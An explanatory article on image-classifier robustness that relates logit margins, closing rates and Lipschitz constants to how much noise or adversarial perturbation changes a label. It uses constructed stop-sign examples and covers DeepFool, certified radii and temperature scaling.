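# Classifier confidence margins and how much noise it takes to change a decision

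## Class scores, the lead over the runner-up, and when the answer changes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Given a photograph of a road sign, it scores every class, such as stop, yield or speed limit, and outputs the one with the highest score as its label. The gap between the highest score and the second highest is the confidence margin, which engineers often treat as a measure of the classifier's confidence. A large margin does not guarantee that the label will stay the same when there is dirt on the sign, the camera is grainy, or somebody tries to fool the system.

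The label changes when another class's score overtakes the top one, so a larger lead over the runner-up helps keep the label stable. But the amount of noise needed to change the label also depends on how fast the noise shrinks that lead, which the scores for the clean image don't show. Two images with the same lead can therefore need very different amounts of noise before their labels change.

### From logits to probabilities

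Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A network with K classes computes K raw numbers in its last layer, which may be negative or larger than one, and a function named softmax then turns them into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a paper on attacks against image classifiers, give the usual name for the raw numbers: the inputs to softmax are logits. With $z_k$ for the logit of class k and $p_k$ for its probability,

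$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them sum to one. The model then returns the label with the highest probability (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*). A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so picking the highest logit gives the same label.

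These are probabilities in the sense that they are positive and sum to one, but the formula doesn't ensure that answers with a probability of 0.84 are right 84 times in 100. The probabilities also depend heavily on the scale of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit has no effect, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor, but doubling logits of 4, 2 and 1 raises the top class's probability from 0.84 to 0.98. A network with all its logits doubled would label each image as before and change its answer under exactly the same disturbances, but with higher confidence throughout.

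### Two ways to measure the lead

The runner-up is the class with the second-highest score. The probability gap is the top class's probability minus the runner-up's. The logit margin is the difference between the two largest logits (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*).

One line of algebra connects them. Let a be the top class and b the runner-up. Dividing one softmax formula by the other cancels the shared denominator and leaves

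$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{z_a - z_b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z_a - z_b = \ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

The logit margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the top two probabilities, while the probability gap is their difference, so two predictions with the same gap can have very different margins. In a two-class problem with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the gap is 0.50 and the logit margin is ln 3, or 1.10. In a ten-class problem with 0.55 for the top class and 0.05 for each of the other nine, the gap is again 0.50, but the margin is ln 11, or 2.40, more than twice as large.

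The gap between the top two probabilities also changes little near certainty. When they go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.999 and 0.001, the gap rises from 0.98 to 0.998, while the logit margin rises from 4.6 to 6.9. The top probability alone is even less informative. In the ten-class case, a top probability of 0.55 had a logit margin of 2.40, but the margin would be 0.20 if one other class had all of the remaining 0.45.

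So the logit margin is the better of the two for working out when a label changes, but doubling every logit doubles the margin without changing any decision. One way to remove this dependence on scale is to divide the margin by another difference between logits. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) covers, among other loss functions, the "difference of logits ratio", which for a correctly classified input divides the lead over the runner-up by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give 2/3, and so do 8, 4 and 2. The ratio needs at least three classes, and it doesn't measure how quickly a disturbance changes the logits.

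### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation is a change to the input. For an image given as a list of pixel values x, it is a list δ of the same length, and the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. Carlini and Wagner represent a colour image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a list of 3hw numbers, each from 0 to 1.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation by turning its list of changes into a single number. Two norms are common. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The largest-pixel norm (the ℓ∞ norm in the literature) is the biggest change to any single value. Ngnawé and colleagues describe the largest-pixel norm as the one researchers use most.

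The choice of norm can reverse which of two changes counts as larger. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, gives a largest-pixel norm of 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of 1.74. Switching one value from fully off to fully on gives 1 for both norms. The second change is therefore about thirty times larger by the largest-pixel norm but smaller by the Euclidean norm. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure is best, since no distance metric perfectly captures what looks similar to a person. Lecuyer and colleagues give a physical example of each kind of change. A sticker on a sign changes a few pixels a lot, while a change in lighting shifts all of them a little.

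Perturbations also differ in where they come from. Random noise is drawn without regard to the classifier. It is usually Gaussian, meaning that each pixel's change comes independently from a bell curve centred on zero. An adversarial perturbation is chosen because it changes the answer, normally with the help of the classifier itself. The best-known method is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's training loss, then moves every pixel by the same small step in the direction that raises it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the aim as lowering confidence and making confusion between classes more likely. With a step of 0.007, roughly the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record,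 Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image network of that time, gave to a photograph. Random noise of that size usually does far less, because its effects on a score largely cancel.

### A stop sign under growing noise

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier has three classes, and its logits for a clean photograph of a stop sign are 4 for stop, 2 for yield and 1 for speed limit. We draw one noise pattern and add that same pattern to the photograph at increasing strength. Each unit of strength lowers the stop logit by 0.6, lowers the yield logit by 0.2 and raises the speed limit logit by 0.4.

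| Noise strength | Logits (stop, yield, speed limit) | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Probability gap | Logit margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 2.0 | stop |
| 1 | 3.4, 1.8, 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.6 | stop |
| 2 | 2.8, 1.6, 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 1.0 | stop |
| 3 | 2.2, 1.4, 2.2 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | tie |
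| 4 | 1.6, 1.2, 2.6 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.0 | speed limit |

*Constructed numbers. Probabilities may not sum to exactly one because of rounding.*

Treating the logits as moving in straight lines is a simplification, but it has some experimental support. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a handwritten 4 step by step along a fast-gradient-sign direction and plotted the logits of all ten digits. The curves were "conspicuously piecewise linear", with straight stretches joined at kinks. Because the test used one image, one small network and an adversarial direction, it supports the shape of the table but none of its values. In a real image, the lines would also bend at high strengths because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Once some pixels reach those limits, more strength no longer adds more of the same pattern.

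The predicted class is stop below strength 3 and speed limit above it. Strength 3 is the flip point for this pattern, the strength at which the predicted class changes. At exactly that strength, both classes score 0.41, and the software breaks the tie by some convention, such as list order.

The label stays the same as long as the top class scores higher than each of the other classes, even if its probability drops below 50%. Here the top probability falls below 50% at a strength of about 2.5, but at strength 2.8 the output is still stop, with probability 0.45 against 0.37 for speed limit and 0.19 for yield. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a paper on finding the smallest perturbation that changes a label, likewise describes the inputs that share a label as those that satisfy all K - 1 pairwise comparisons. When the logits are linear functions of the input, each comparison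 cuts the input space with a flat plane, and the region that shares a label is a polyhedron. Its surface is part of the decision boundary, the set of inputs on which two classes tie for the highest score.

If two of K classes tie for the highest probability, with p each, then p is at most 1/2 because their sum cannot exceed one. No other class can have more than p, so K times p must be at least one, and p is at least 1/K. With two classes, both limits are 1/2 and every tie is at 50%, which is probably where the assumption comes from. With three classes, a tie can occur anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.50. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the lower limit is 0.001. A top probability above one half guarantees the label, because the other classes share less than half, but a drop below one half does not mean the label has changed.

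In practice, the winning class can have a low probability. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tested black and white rectangles on pictures of traffic signs, and the wrong labels had probabilities from about 23% to over 95%.

The stop sign's label also flips to an unexpected class, speed limit. On the clean photograph, the runner-up is yield, which trails stop by the logit margin of 2.0 and has almost three times the probability of speed limit. But this noise pattern lowers yield's logit as well as stop's, so stop's lead over yield shrinks by only 0.4 per unit of strength, while its lead over speed limit shrinks by 1.0. Speed limit passes yield at a strength of about 1.7 and catches stop at 3, so yield never gets the label. Yield would draw level with stop only at 5, when speed limit would already be two logits ahead of both.

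The probabilities can be misleading about which class will overtake the leader first. Yield's probability rises from 0.11 to 0.18 over the first two steps even though its logit is falling the whole time, only because stop's logit falls faster. Comparing each lead with the rate at which it closes is a better way to identify the class that will overtake first. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do this for linear classifiers to find the nearest part of the decision boundary.

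*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) added noise of increasing width to photographs. At a width of 0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet classified almost every image as a bottle. If every noisy photograph ends up as a bottle, the runner-up on the clean photograph cannot have decided the outcome. The dominant category was usually different for other networks and other kinds of distortion, and the dominant categories did not match how common the categories were in the training data. These networks are more than a decade old, and current ones may well behave differently.

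A perturbation cannot change the label if it moves every logit by less than half the logit margin, whichever rival gains. *FragileFlow* (2026) gives a short proof. If no logit moves by more than ε, the top class loses at most ε and any rival gains at most ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2ε. The constructed stop sign has a margin of 2.0, so its label stays the same as long as every logit moves by less than 1. Stop's logit moves the most, at 0.6 per unit of strength, so the guarantee covers strengths up to about 1.7.

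In fact the label survives to 3. The guarantee is cautious because it assumes that the top class falls and a rival rises by the full ε, whereas in the table "speed limit" rises by less than "stop" falls. The guarantee also covers only changes in the logits. The amount of noise in the photograph needed to move a logit by 1 depends on the network and can't be read from the margin.

### A changed answer and a wrong answer

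A flip is a change of label, and whether the new label is wrong is a separate matter. Papers on robustness do not all count the same thing. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what each one compares with the label of the perturbed input:

- "Prediction change" compares it with the classifier's own label for the original input.
- "Corrupted instance" compares it with the true class of the original input.
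- "Error region" compares it with the true class of the perturbed input.

The flip from stop to speed limit introduces an error only if the first answer was right, assuming the noise is too faint to change which sign the photograph shows. If the photograph shows a stop sign, the flip is an error under every definition. If it shows a speed-limit sign that the classifier had misread, the noise has corrected a mistake, and only the prediction-change definition counts the flip as a failure. If it shows a yield sign, the classifier is wrong both before and after the flip. The corrupted-instance definition counts a misread sign as a failure even without noise. Carlini and Wagner point out that this affects averages, because if a classifier is right on 80% of images, the easiest attack needs a change of size zero on the other 20%.

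According to Diochnos and colleagues, the definitions agree if the classifier's first answer is right and the perturbation doesn't change the true class. Both assumptions are reasonable for faint noise on a clear photograph of a road sign that the classifier reads correctly, but they don't always hold. For a family of simple logical rules, Diochnos and colleagues found that the definitions can give significantly different figures for robustness, and they recommend the error-region version. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that the error-region version usually can't be measured, because perturbed inputs come without true labels, and uses the corrupted-instance version instead.

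Benchmarks also mix these approaches. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) counts errors against the true class when it tests networks on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity. For its sequences of perturbed images, it reports a "flip probability", which measures how often the prediction changes. A network that gives the same wrong label throughout a sequence has a flip probability of zero, even though every prediction is an error. The flip point also concerns only changes in the prediction, not whether it is correct.

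When the true class is known, the margin can also be defined as the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* explains that this true-class margin is positive when the classifier is right and zero or negative when it is wrong. It equals the logit margin on a correctly classified input. On a misclassified input the two differ, because the logit margin measures the top class's lead and never goes below zero. In the constructed table, the logit margin is 1.0 at both strength 2 and strength 4. If the sign really is a stop sign, the true-class margin is +1.0 at strength 2 and -1.0 at strength 4. A classifier on the road doesn't have the true label, so it can compute only the logit margin, which is the same in both cases.

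## How a lead in scores translates into a size of perturbation

How much noise it takes to change a classifier's decision depends on both its lead in scores and how fast its logits change with the pixels, which differs between noise patterns and between networks. A classifier that scores "stop sign" at 0.84 and the runner-up at 0.11 is therefore not necessarily harder to disturb than one that scores them at 0.55 and 0.40.

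### The flip point along a line

Take one input and one fixed pattern of change, and add the pattern at strength s. Suppose that every logit changes in a straight line, so that class k has the logit $z_k + r_k s$, where $z_k$ is its logit on the clean input and $r_k$ is the change per unit of strength. If a is the top class on the clean input, its lead over a rival j at strength s is

$$(z_a + r_a s) - (z_j + r_j s) = (z_a - z_j) - (r_j - r_a)\,s$$

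The difference $c_j = r_j - r_a$ is the closing rate of class j, the number of logits by which it gains on the top class per unit of strength. A rival with a zero or negative closing rate never catches up. Any other rival draws level when the strength reaches its initial deficit divided by its closing rate. The label changes when the first of them gets there, so the flip point is

$$s^* = \min_{j:\, c_j > 0} \frac{z_a - z_j}{c_j}$$

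For the constructed stop sign, the formula gives 2/0.4 = 5 for yield and 3/1.0 = 3 for speed limit, so the smallest perturbation that changes the decision has size 3.

If we subtract the same noise pattern from the photograph instead of adding it, every closing rate changes sign and the stop logit moves further ahead of both rivals. As long as the logits change linearly, the label never changes, whereas adding the pattern flips it at strength 3. The clean photograph has the same probability gap, 0.73, in both cases, so the gap alone can't determine whether a perturbation changes the decision.

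If the closing rates stay the same, a larger lead means that it takes a larger perturbation to change the decision. Raising stop's clean logit from 4 to 5 moves the flip point from 3 to 4. But the lead in the formula must be measured in logits, not probabilities, and over every class that is gaining, because the first class to overtake stop may have started in third place.

### The exact distance for a linear classifier

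The flip point is specific to one direction, whereas the input margin is the size of the smallest change in any direction that alters the predicted class. Finding the margin therefore means finding the direction in which the smallest change brings another class's score level with the predicted class's. For a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the input values, the margin can be calculated exactly.

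With two classes, let f(x) = w · x + b be the difference between the two logits, where w · x multiplies each input value by its weight and adds the results. Moving a distance t in a direction u, with u scaled to length one, changes f by t(w · u). The product w · u is largest when u points the same way as w, and it then equals the Euclidean norm of the weights, written ‖w‖. No direction closes the lead faster than that, so the distance to the decision boundary is

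$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

This is the perpendicular distance from a point to a flat surface. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give the perturbation that moves the point to the surface, $w$ multiplied by $-f(x)/\|w\|_2^2$.

With more classes, each rival has its own flat surface where it ties with the top class, and the nearest one counts:

$$\min_{j \neq a} \frac{z_a - z_j}{\|w_a - w_j\|_2}$$

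Here $w_a$ and $w_j$ are the weights of the two classes. This is the flip-point formula with each rival's closing rate replaced by its maximum over all directions of unit length.

Suppose that the stop-sign classifier is linear and takes two numbers as input instead of a photograph. Raising the first number by one has the same effect as one unit of noise in the running example. Raising the second by one lowers the stop logit by 0.57, raises yield by 0.39 and raises speed limit by 0.18, so yield gains 0.96 on stop and speed limit gains 0.75. The fastest closing rate for yield is then the square root of 0.4² + 0.96², or 1.04.

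| Rival | Lead of stop | Closing rate, first number only | Flip point, first number only | Fastest closing rate | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.04 | 1.92 |
| Speed limit | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 2.40 |

*Constructed numbers.*

The input margin is 1.92, and the shortest perturbation raises the first number by 0.74 and the second by 1.78. This changes the label from stop sign to yield sign, whereas the noise pattern changes it to speed-limit sign. The new label can therefore depend on the direction of the change.

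The distance also depends on the norm. If the size of a perturbation is its largest single change, every input value can move by the full amount at once, each in the direction that reduces the lead. The lead can then shrink at a rate of up to the sum of the absolute weight differences, which is 1.36 for yield and 1.75 for speed limit. Dividing each lead by its rate gives distances of 1.47 and 1.71.

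Deep networks aren't linear in their pixels, but their last layer is linear in its inputs, which are called features. Ngnawé and colleagues apply the distance formula there. If the weights of every pair of classes are equally far apart, all the denominators are equal, and the distance in feature space is proportional to the logit margin. The distance in pixels may not be, because the earlier layers can stretch or shrink distances by very different amounts.

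### DeepFool and curved boundaries

Finding the exact input margin of a deep network is intractable in general, as Ngnawé and colleagues note. DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, estimates it by treating the network as linear over a short distance, taking the linear step, and then looking again. It uses the gradient of each logit, which is the list of rates at which that logit changes with each pixel value. The procedure runs as follows:

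1. Compute every logit and its gradient at the current image.
2. Treat the gradients as the weights of a linear classifier and calculate the distance to each rival's boundary.
3. Move the image straight towards the nearest of these boundaries, just far enough to reach it.
4. Run the network on the new image. If the label is still the original one, start again from there.

In the two-class case, this is a version of Newton's method, which finds where a curve crosses zero by following tangents. The steps tend to end on the boundary, where the classes' scores are equal, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

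On ImageNet photographs, the average length of the perturbation, as a fraction of the length of the image, was 0.0019 for GoogLeNet and 0.0027 for CaffeNet, an older network. Both lengths are in the Euclidean norm. GoogLeNet made fewer errors on clean photographs (31.3% against 42.6%), yet a smaller change was enough to alter its answer.

The fast gradient sign method gave 0.047 for GoogLeNet, about 25 times as much. Part of that difference arises because the comparison used one step size for all images, large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of them. Even so, a weak attack can make a network look far more robust than it is.

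DeepFool has the same weakness to a lesser degree. At each step it moves toward the boundary that appears nearest from the current point, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that this greedy choice may miss the shortest perturbation. Any perturbation that changes the label is at least as long as the input margin, so the length of the one DeepFool finds is an upper limit on that margin.

A single linear step estimates the margin with less computation. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025), which compares methods for training robust networks, describes a loss function from Elsayed and colleagues that estimates each image's margin as the difference between two logits divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients. The loss penalises images whose estimated margin is below a chosen minimum. Exact weight updates would require gradients of gradients, which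 take a lot of computation, so the method treats the denominator as a constant during each update.

In their version, Brooks and colleagues save more time by estimating the distance only to the wrong class with the highest logit. In the two-number example, this method would correctly choose yield, which is both the runner-up and the nearest class. If speed limit's fastest closing rate were 2 instead of 1.25, the method would still choose yield, even though speed limit's boundary would be nearer, at a distance of only 1.5.

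A gradient describes the slope at one point. If the logits are almost flat around a photograph but drop steeply a little further on, the one-step estimate puts the boundary much too far away. For this reason, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) warn in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that measuring gradients can create a false sense of security. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the slope everywhere the perturbation could go.

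### A guarantee that holds in every direction

The simplest guarantee is that a lead above 2e survives if no score moves by more than e, whatever the cause. *FragileFlow* applies this rule to changes in a model's weights, comparing the scores that two versions of a model give to the same perturbed input. Applying the rule to noise in a photograph requires the Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the scores can move for a given amount of noise.

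A network's logits have Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

where F(x) is the list of logits. In words, moving the input by some distance moves the list of logits by at most L times that distance. Mathematicians often reserve the name for the smallest L that works, but any larger number also gives a valid guarantee.

Suppose that a perturbation has length r. The list of logits then moves by at most Lr. That movement does the most damage to a lead when the top class falls and one rival rises by the same amount t, while every other logit stays put. Such a movement has length $\sqrt{t^2 + t^2} = \sqrt{2}\,t$ and shrinks the lead by 2t, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times its length. So the lead can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$, and no perturbation shorter than

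$$\frac{\text{logit margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the answer. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. With a margin of 2 and L = 4, it gives 2/(1.414 × 4) = 0.35.

A certified radius is a perturbation size below which the predicted class provably can't change. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a Euclidean radius of 0.35 allows a change of about 0.006 in every pixel value, or about one and a half of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. It also allows a change of 0.35 in one value if the rest stay the same.

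In the largest-pixel norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by 2L, where L is now the most any single logit can move per unit of the largest pixel change. This is the 2e rule with e equal to L times the size of the perturbation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states a version for the whole family of norms that includes these two, provided L uses the same norm for input and output.

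Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, that once L is known, a single run of the network on a photograph gives both the label and its certified radius. Like the flip point, the radius concerns only whether the label changes, not whether it is correct.

To cover every direction, the guarantee replaces each rival's closing rate in the flip-point formula with $\sqrt{2}\,L$, which is at least as high as any rival's closing rate in any direction from any input. The certified radius can therefore be smaller than the distance to the nearest boundary. In the constructed two-number classifier, the smallest valid L is about 0.93, so $\sqrt{2}\,L$ is 1.32 and the certified radius is 1.5. The nearest boundary is 1.92 away, because yield's fastest closing rate is only 1.04.

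We also can't tell from the guarantee which of two photographs is more fragile. A photograph with a margin of 2 gets twice the certified radius of one with a margin of 1, but both radii are lower limits on the distance to the decision boundary, so the photograph with the smaller margin may be further from its boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues make this point about Lipschitz limits in general, although they found that score margin and distance to the boundary rank images similarly in most of the robustly trained networks they tested.

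### Why the guarantee is usually too cautious

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, notes that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. The usual substitute is to compute a constant for each layer and multiply them together.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper limit on the network's constant, but it is often far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers return the original numbers, so the true constant is 1. The change in input that one layer stretches most rarely produces the change that the next layer stretches most, and the resulting overestimate compounds with depth.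 For twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each, the product is more than 3,000.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each approximation costs. They compared four quantities for a network with ordinary training:

- the margin divided by their computed upper limit on L
- the margin divided by an estimate of the true L for the whole input space
- the margin divided by an estimate of L near the particular image
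- the length of the smallest perturbation that DeepFool found

The figures in the list increase by successive factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. The attack therefore seems to have needed a perturbation roughly 80 times longer than the guarantee allowed, with nearly all of the difference coming from the computed limit on L. This split is approximate because the two estimates of L were the largest gradients that a search found. The true constants may be higher, in which case the factor of 39.9 overstates how much of the difference is due to the layer-by-layer calculation.

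Some of the slack is easy to remove. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ allows for the worst possible pair of classes, but the last layer's weights are known, so the weight difference for each pair can be computed. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore also give a version that divides each lead by the norm of that pair's weight difference and by the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers alone. This takes the exact distance in feature space and converts it to pixels using a limit on how much the earlier layers can stretch distances. Their experiments, including the comparison above, already used this version, so the main problem remains.

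### Training for a small Lipschitz constant

Engineers can also build a network so that they know L in advance, instead of estimating it after training. If no layer has a constant above 1, the product of the layers' constants is at most 1, however many layers there are. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, so training must keep that factor at or below 1.

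Brau and colleagues sort the methods by how they impose the limit. Some add a penalty to the training loss, which keeps the weights close to the limit but doesn't enforce it. Others either pass freely chosen parameters through a formula whose output always satisfies the limit, or use a training procedure that moves only between permitted weights.

A small L is not useful without a decent margin, since a network that gives the same scores to every image has L = 0 and recognises nothing. Training therefore has to raise the margin relative to L. Tsuzuku and colleagues do this by adding $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to the logit of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they want to guarantee. The correct class then scores highest only if its original lead is large enough that no perturbation up to size c can change the decision. Setting c too high lowers accuracy, because the best the network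 can then do is give constant scores.

Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz network (one whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1) on a single image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network, a ResNet-56, had a logit margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Its label was therefore safe over more than three times the distance, even though its margin was thirty times smaller. A larger lead in one network doesn't necessarily mean more robustness than a smaller lead in another, though we can't tell from one image how typical this result is.

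The usual score for such networks is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. Progress on large images was slow for years. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and reported certified robust accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1.

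Other work seeks tighter limits on L than the product of the individual layers' limits. The accurate methods solve one large optimisation problem for the whole network, which becomes unmanageable as the network grows. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) break this problem into smaller ones, one layer at a time. They report much tighter limits on L and shorter running times, with competitive accuracy, in tests that included CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

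More training data also helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy. The approach doesn't yet extend well to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Standard attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their slope grows without limit as the input grows, and they have no Lipschitz constant. Replacements with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

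A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found flaws in the published code of GloRo, one of these training methods. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common way of calculating how much a layer can stretch its input approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. This is dangerous because the certificate may then cover perturbations that change the decision.

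### Rescaling the logits

Engineers usually rescale logits by dividing them all by a positive number T, the temperature, before softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 raises the highest one towards 1.

In the constructed stop-sign example, the temperature divides both the leads and the closing rates by the same amount, because the effect of the noise is also divided by the temperature.

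| Temperature | Stop probability, clean | Probability gap, clean | Lead over speed limit | Closing rate of speed limit | Flip point | Stop probability at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.45 |

*Constructed numbers.*

The stop sign's clean probability can be 0.63, 0.84 or 0.98, depending on the temperature, but the label still flips at strength 3. A very high temperature would bring that probability close to one third, and a very low one would bring it close to 1, without changing the flip point. A difference in confidence between two networks may therefore reflect a difference in temperature. Within one network, the logit margin is still useful for comparing photographs, because rescaling multiplies all the margins by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

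Chiron and colleagues show that the Lipschitz guarantee behaves the same way. Dividing the logits by T divides both the margin and L by T, so the certified radius stays the same. They study temperature scaling, a standard technique that picks T on a separate set of images to make confidence match accuracy, so that answers with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Because the radius doesn't change, temperature scaling can correct overconfidence but can't make a network more robust.

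Limiting L during training does more than rescale the logits, because the network has to learn a different function. Chiron and colleagues trained networks with various limits on L and found that confidence matched accuracy best at a limit of about 32. When they instead rescaled the logits of the trained network with a limit of 1, the best factor was 1.85. It would have been about 32 if training with a looser limit only stretched the logits. They attribute most of the difference to accuracy, since the network with a limit of 32 made far fewer mistakes, which justified higher confidence.

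LiST uses the temperature T to set the limit on L. After each pass through the training data, it calculates the best T and divides the limit by it. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident, until T settles at 1. The trained network then needs no temperature correction and still has certified radii. This is a reasonable way to choose a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, though it may not give a user the particular radius they need.

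### When the disturbance acts on the scores

The lead would be a better guide to the flip point than the formula suggests if large leads tended to go with slow closing rates, and a worse one if they tended to go with fast closing rates. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) measured the relationship over whole test sets, but it altered a classifier's output scores, not its input images.

Someone can copy a commercial classifier by sending it images, collecting the probabilities it returns and training a new model on them. To spoil the copy, the owner can choose a penalty for each image and class, multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the logarithm of the corresponding probability. Each score then changes linearly with the strength, so the flip-point formula is exact.

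For each image, Ullah and Khojasteh recorded the logit margin and the closing rate of the fastest-gaining rival. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, half of the margins were below 5.5, a tenth were below 0.7 and a tenth were above 15.0. The median closing rate was 17.4 logits per unit of strength. The rank correlation between margin and closing rate was 0.12 on CIFAR-100 and 0.18 on CIFAR-10, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order and 0 means no relationship. Rivals therefore gained about as fast on images with large leads as on other images.

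The margin still gives a fair idea of which images in a large set will flip early, though two images with the same margin can flip at different strengths. When closing rates are unrelated to margins, the smallest leads tend to disappear first, and Ullah and Khojasteh saw the labels flip in roughly that order. At a strength of 0.5, the penalty had changed 26.1% of the labels on CIFAR-100 and 14.8% on CIFAR-10. Their own defence, ADS-C, calculates the flip point for every image and keeps the penalty below it, so customers always get the original label.

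The correlations may not hold for noise in a photograph. The penalty comes from a separate small network and doesn't depend on the classifier's margins, so there was little reason to expect a strong relationship. Noise in the input passes through the same layers that produce the margin, so the closing rate could be much more closely related to the lead.

The effect of temperature on a flip point depends on whether the perturbation is added before or after the logits are divided by the temperature T. If the owner adds the penalty after the division, the leads shrink but the closing rates don't, so every flip point is divided by T. At a temperature of 2, the constructed stop sign would flip at 1.5/1.0 = 1.5 instead of 3 if the same shifts acted on its scores after the division. Ullah and Khojasteh confirmed the effect on CIFAR-100. A penalty of strength 0.2 lowered the classifier's accuracy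 by at most one or two percentage points at the normal temperature. At a temperature of 4, the formula predicted a loss of 26.9 points, and they measured 25.1.

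## Why random noise and worst-case perturbations give different answers

A flip point is defined for one fixed pattern of change. Camera noise forms a new pattern with every photograph, so we can only give the probability that random noise of a given strength changes the label. This probability is often close to zero even when a tiny adversarial perturbation would change the label, mainly because images have so many pixels.

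### The probability of a flip at one flat boundary

Suppose that an image lies at a distance r from a flat decision boundary and that no other boundary is near. We add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Most of this noise moves the image sideways, parallel to the boundary, which has no effect on the label. To find how far the noise moves the image towards the boundary, take the vector of length one that points straight at it, multiply each value's noise by the matching entry of that vector, and add the products. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, and because the squared weights add up to one, its standard deviation is still σ. The label changes if the sum exceeds r, so

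$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below t. For a boundary at distance 1 and an image with 3,072 input values, this gives:

| σ per input value | Probability of a flip | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00003 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 55 |
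| 2 | 0.31 | 111 |

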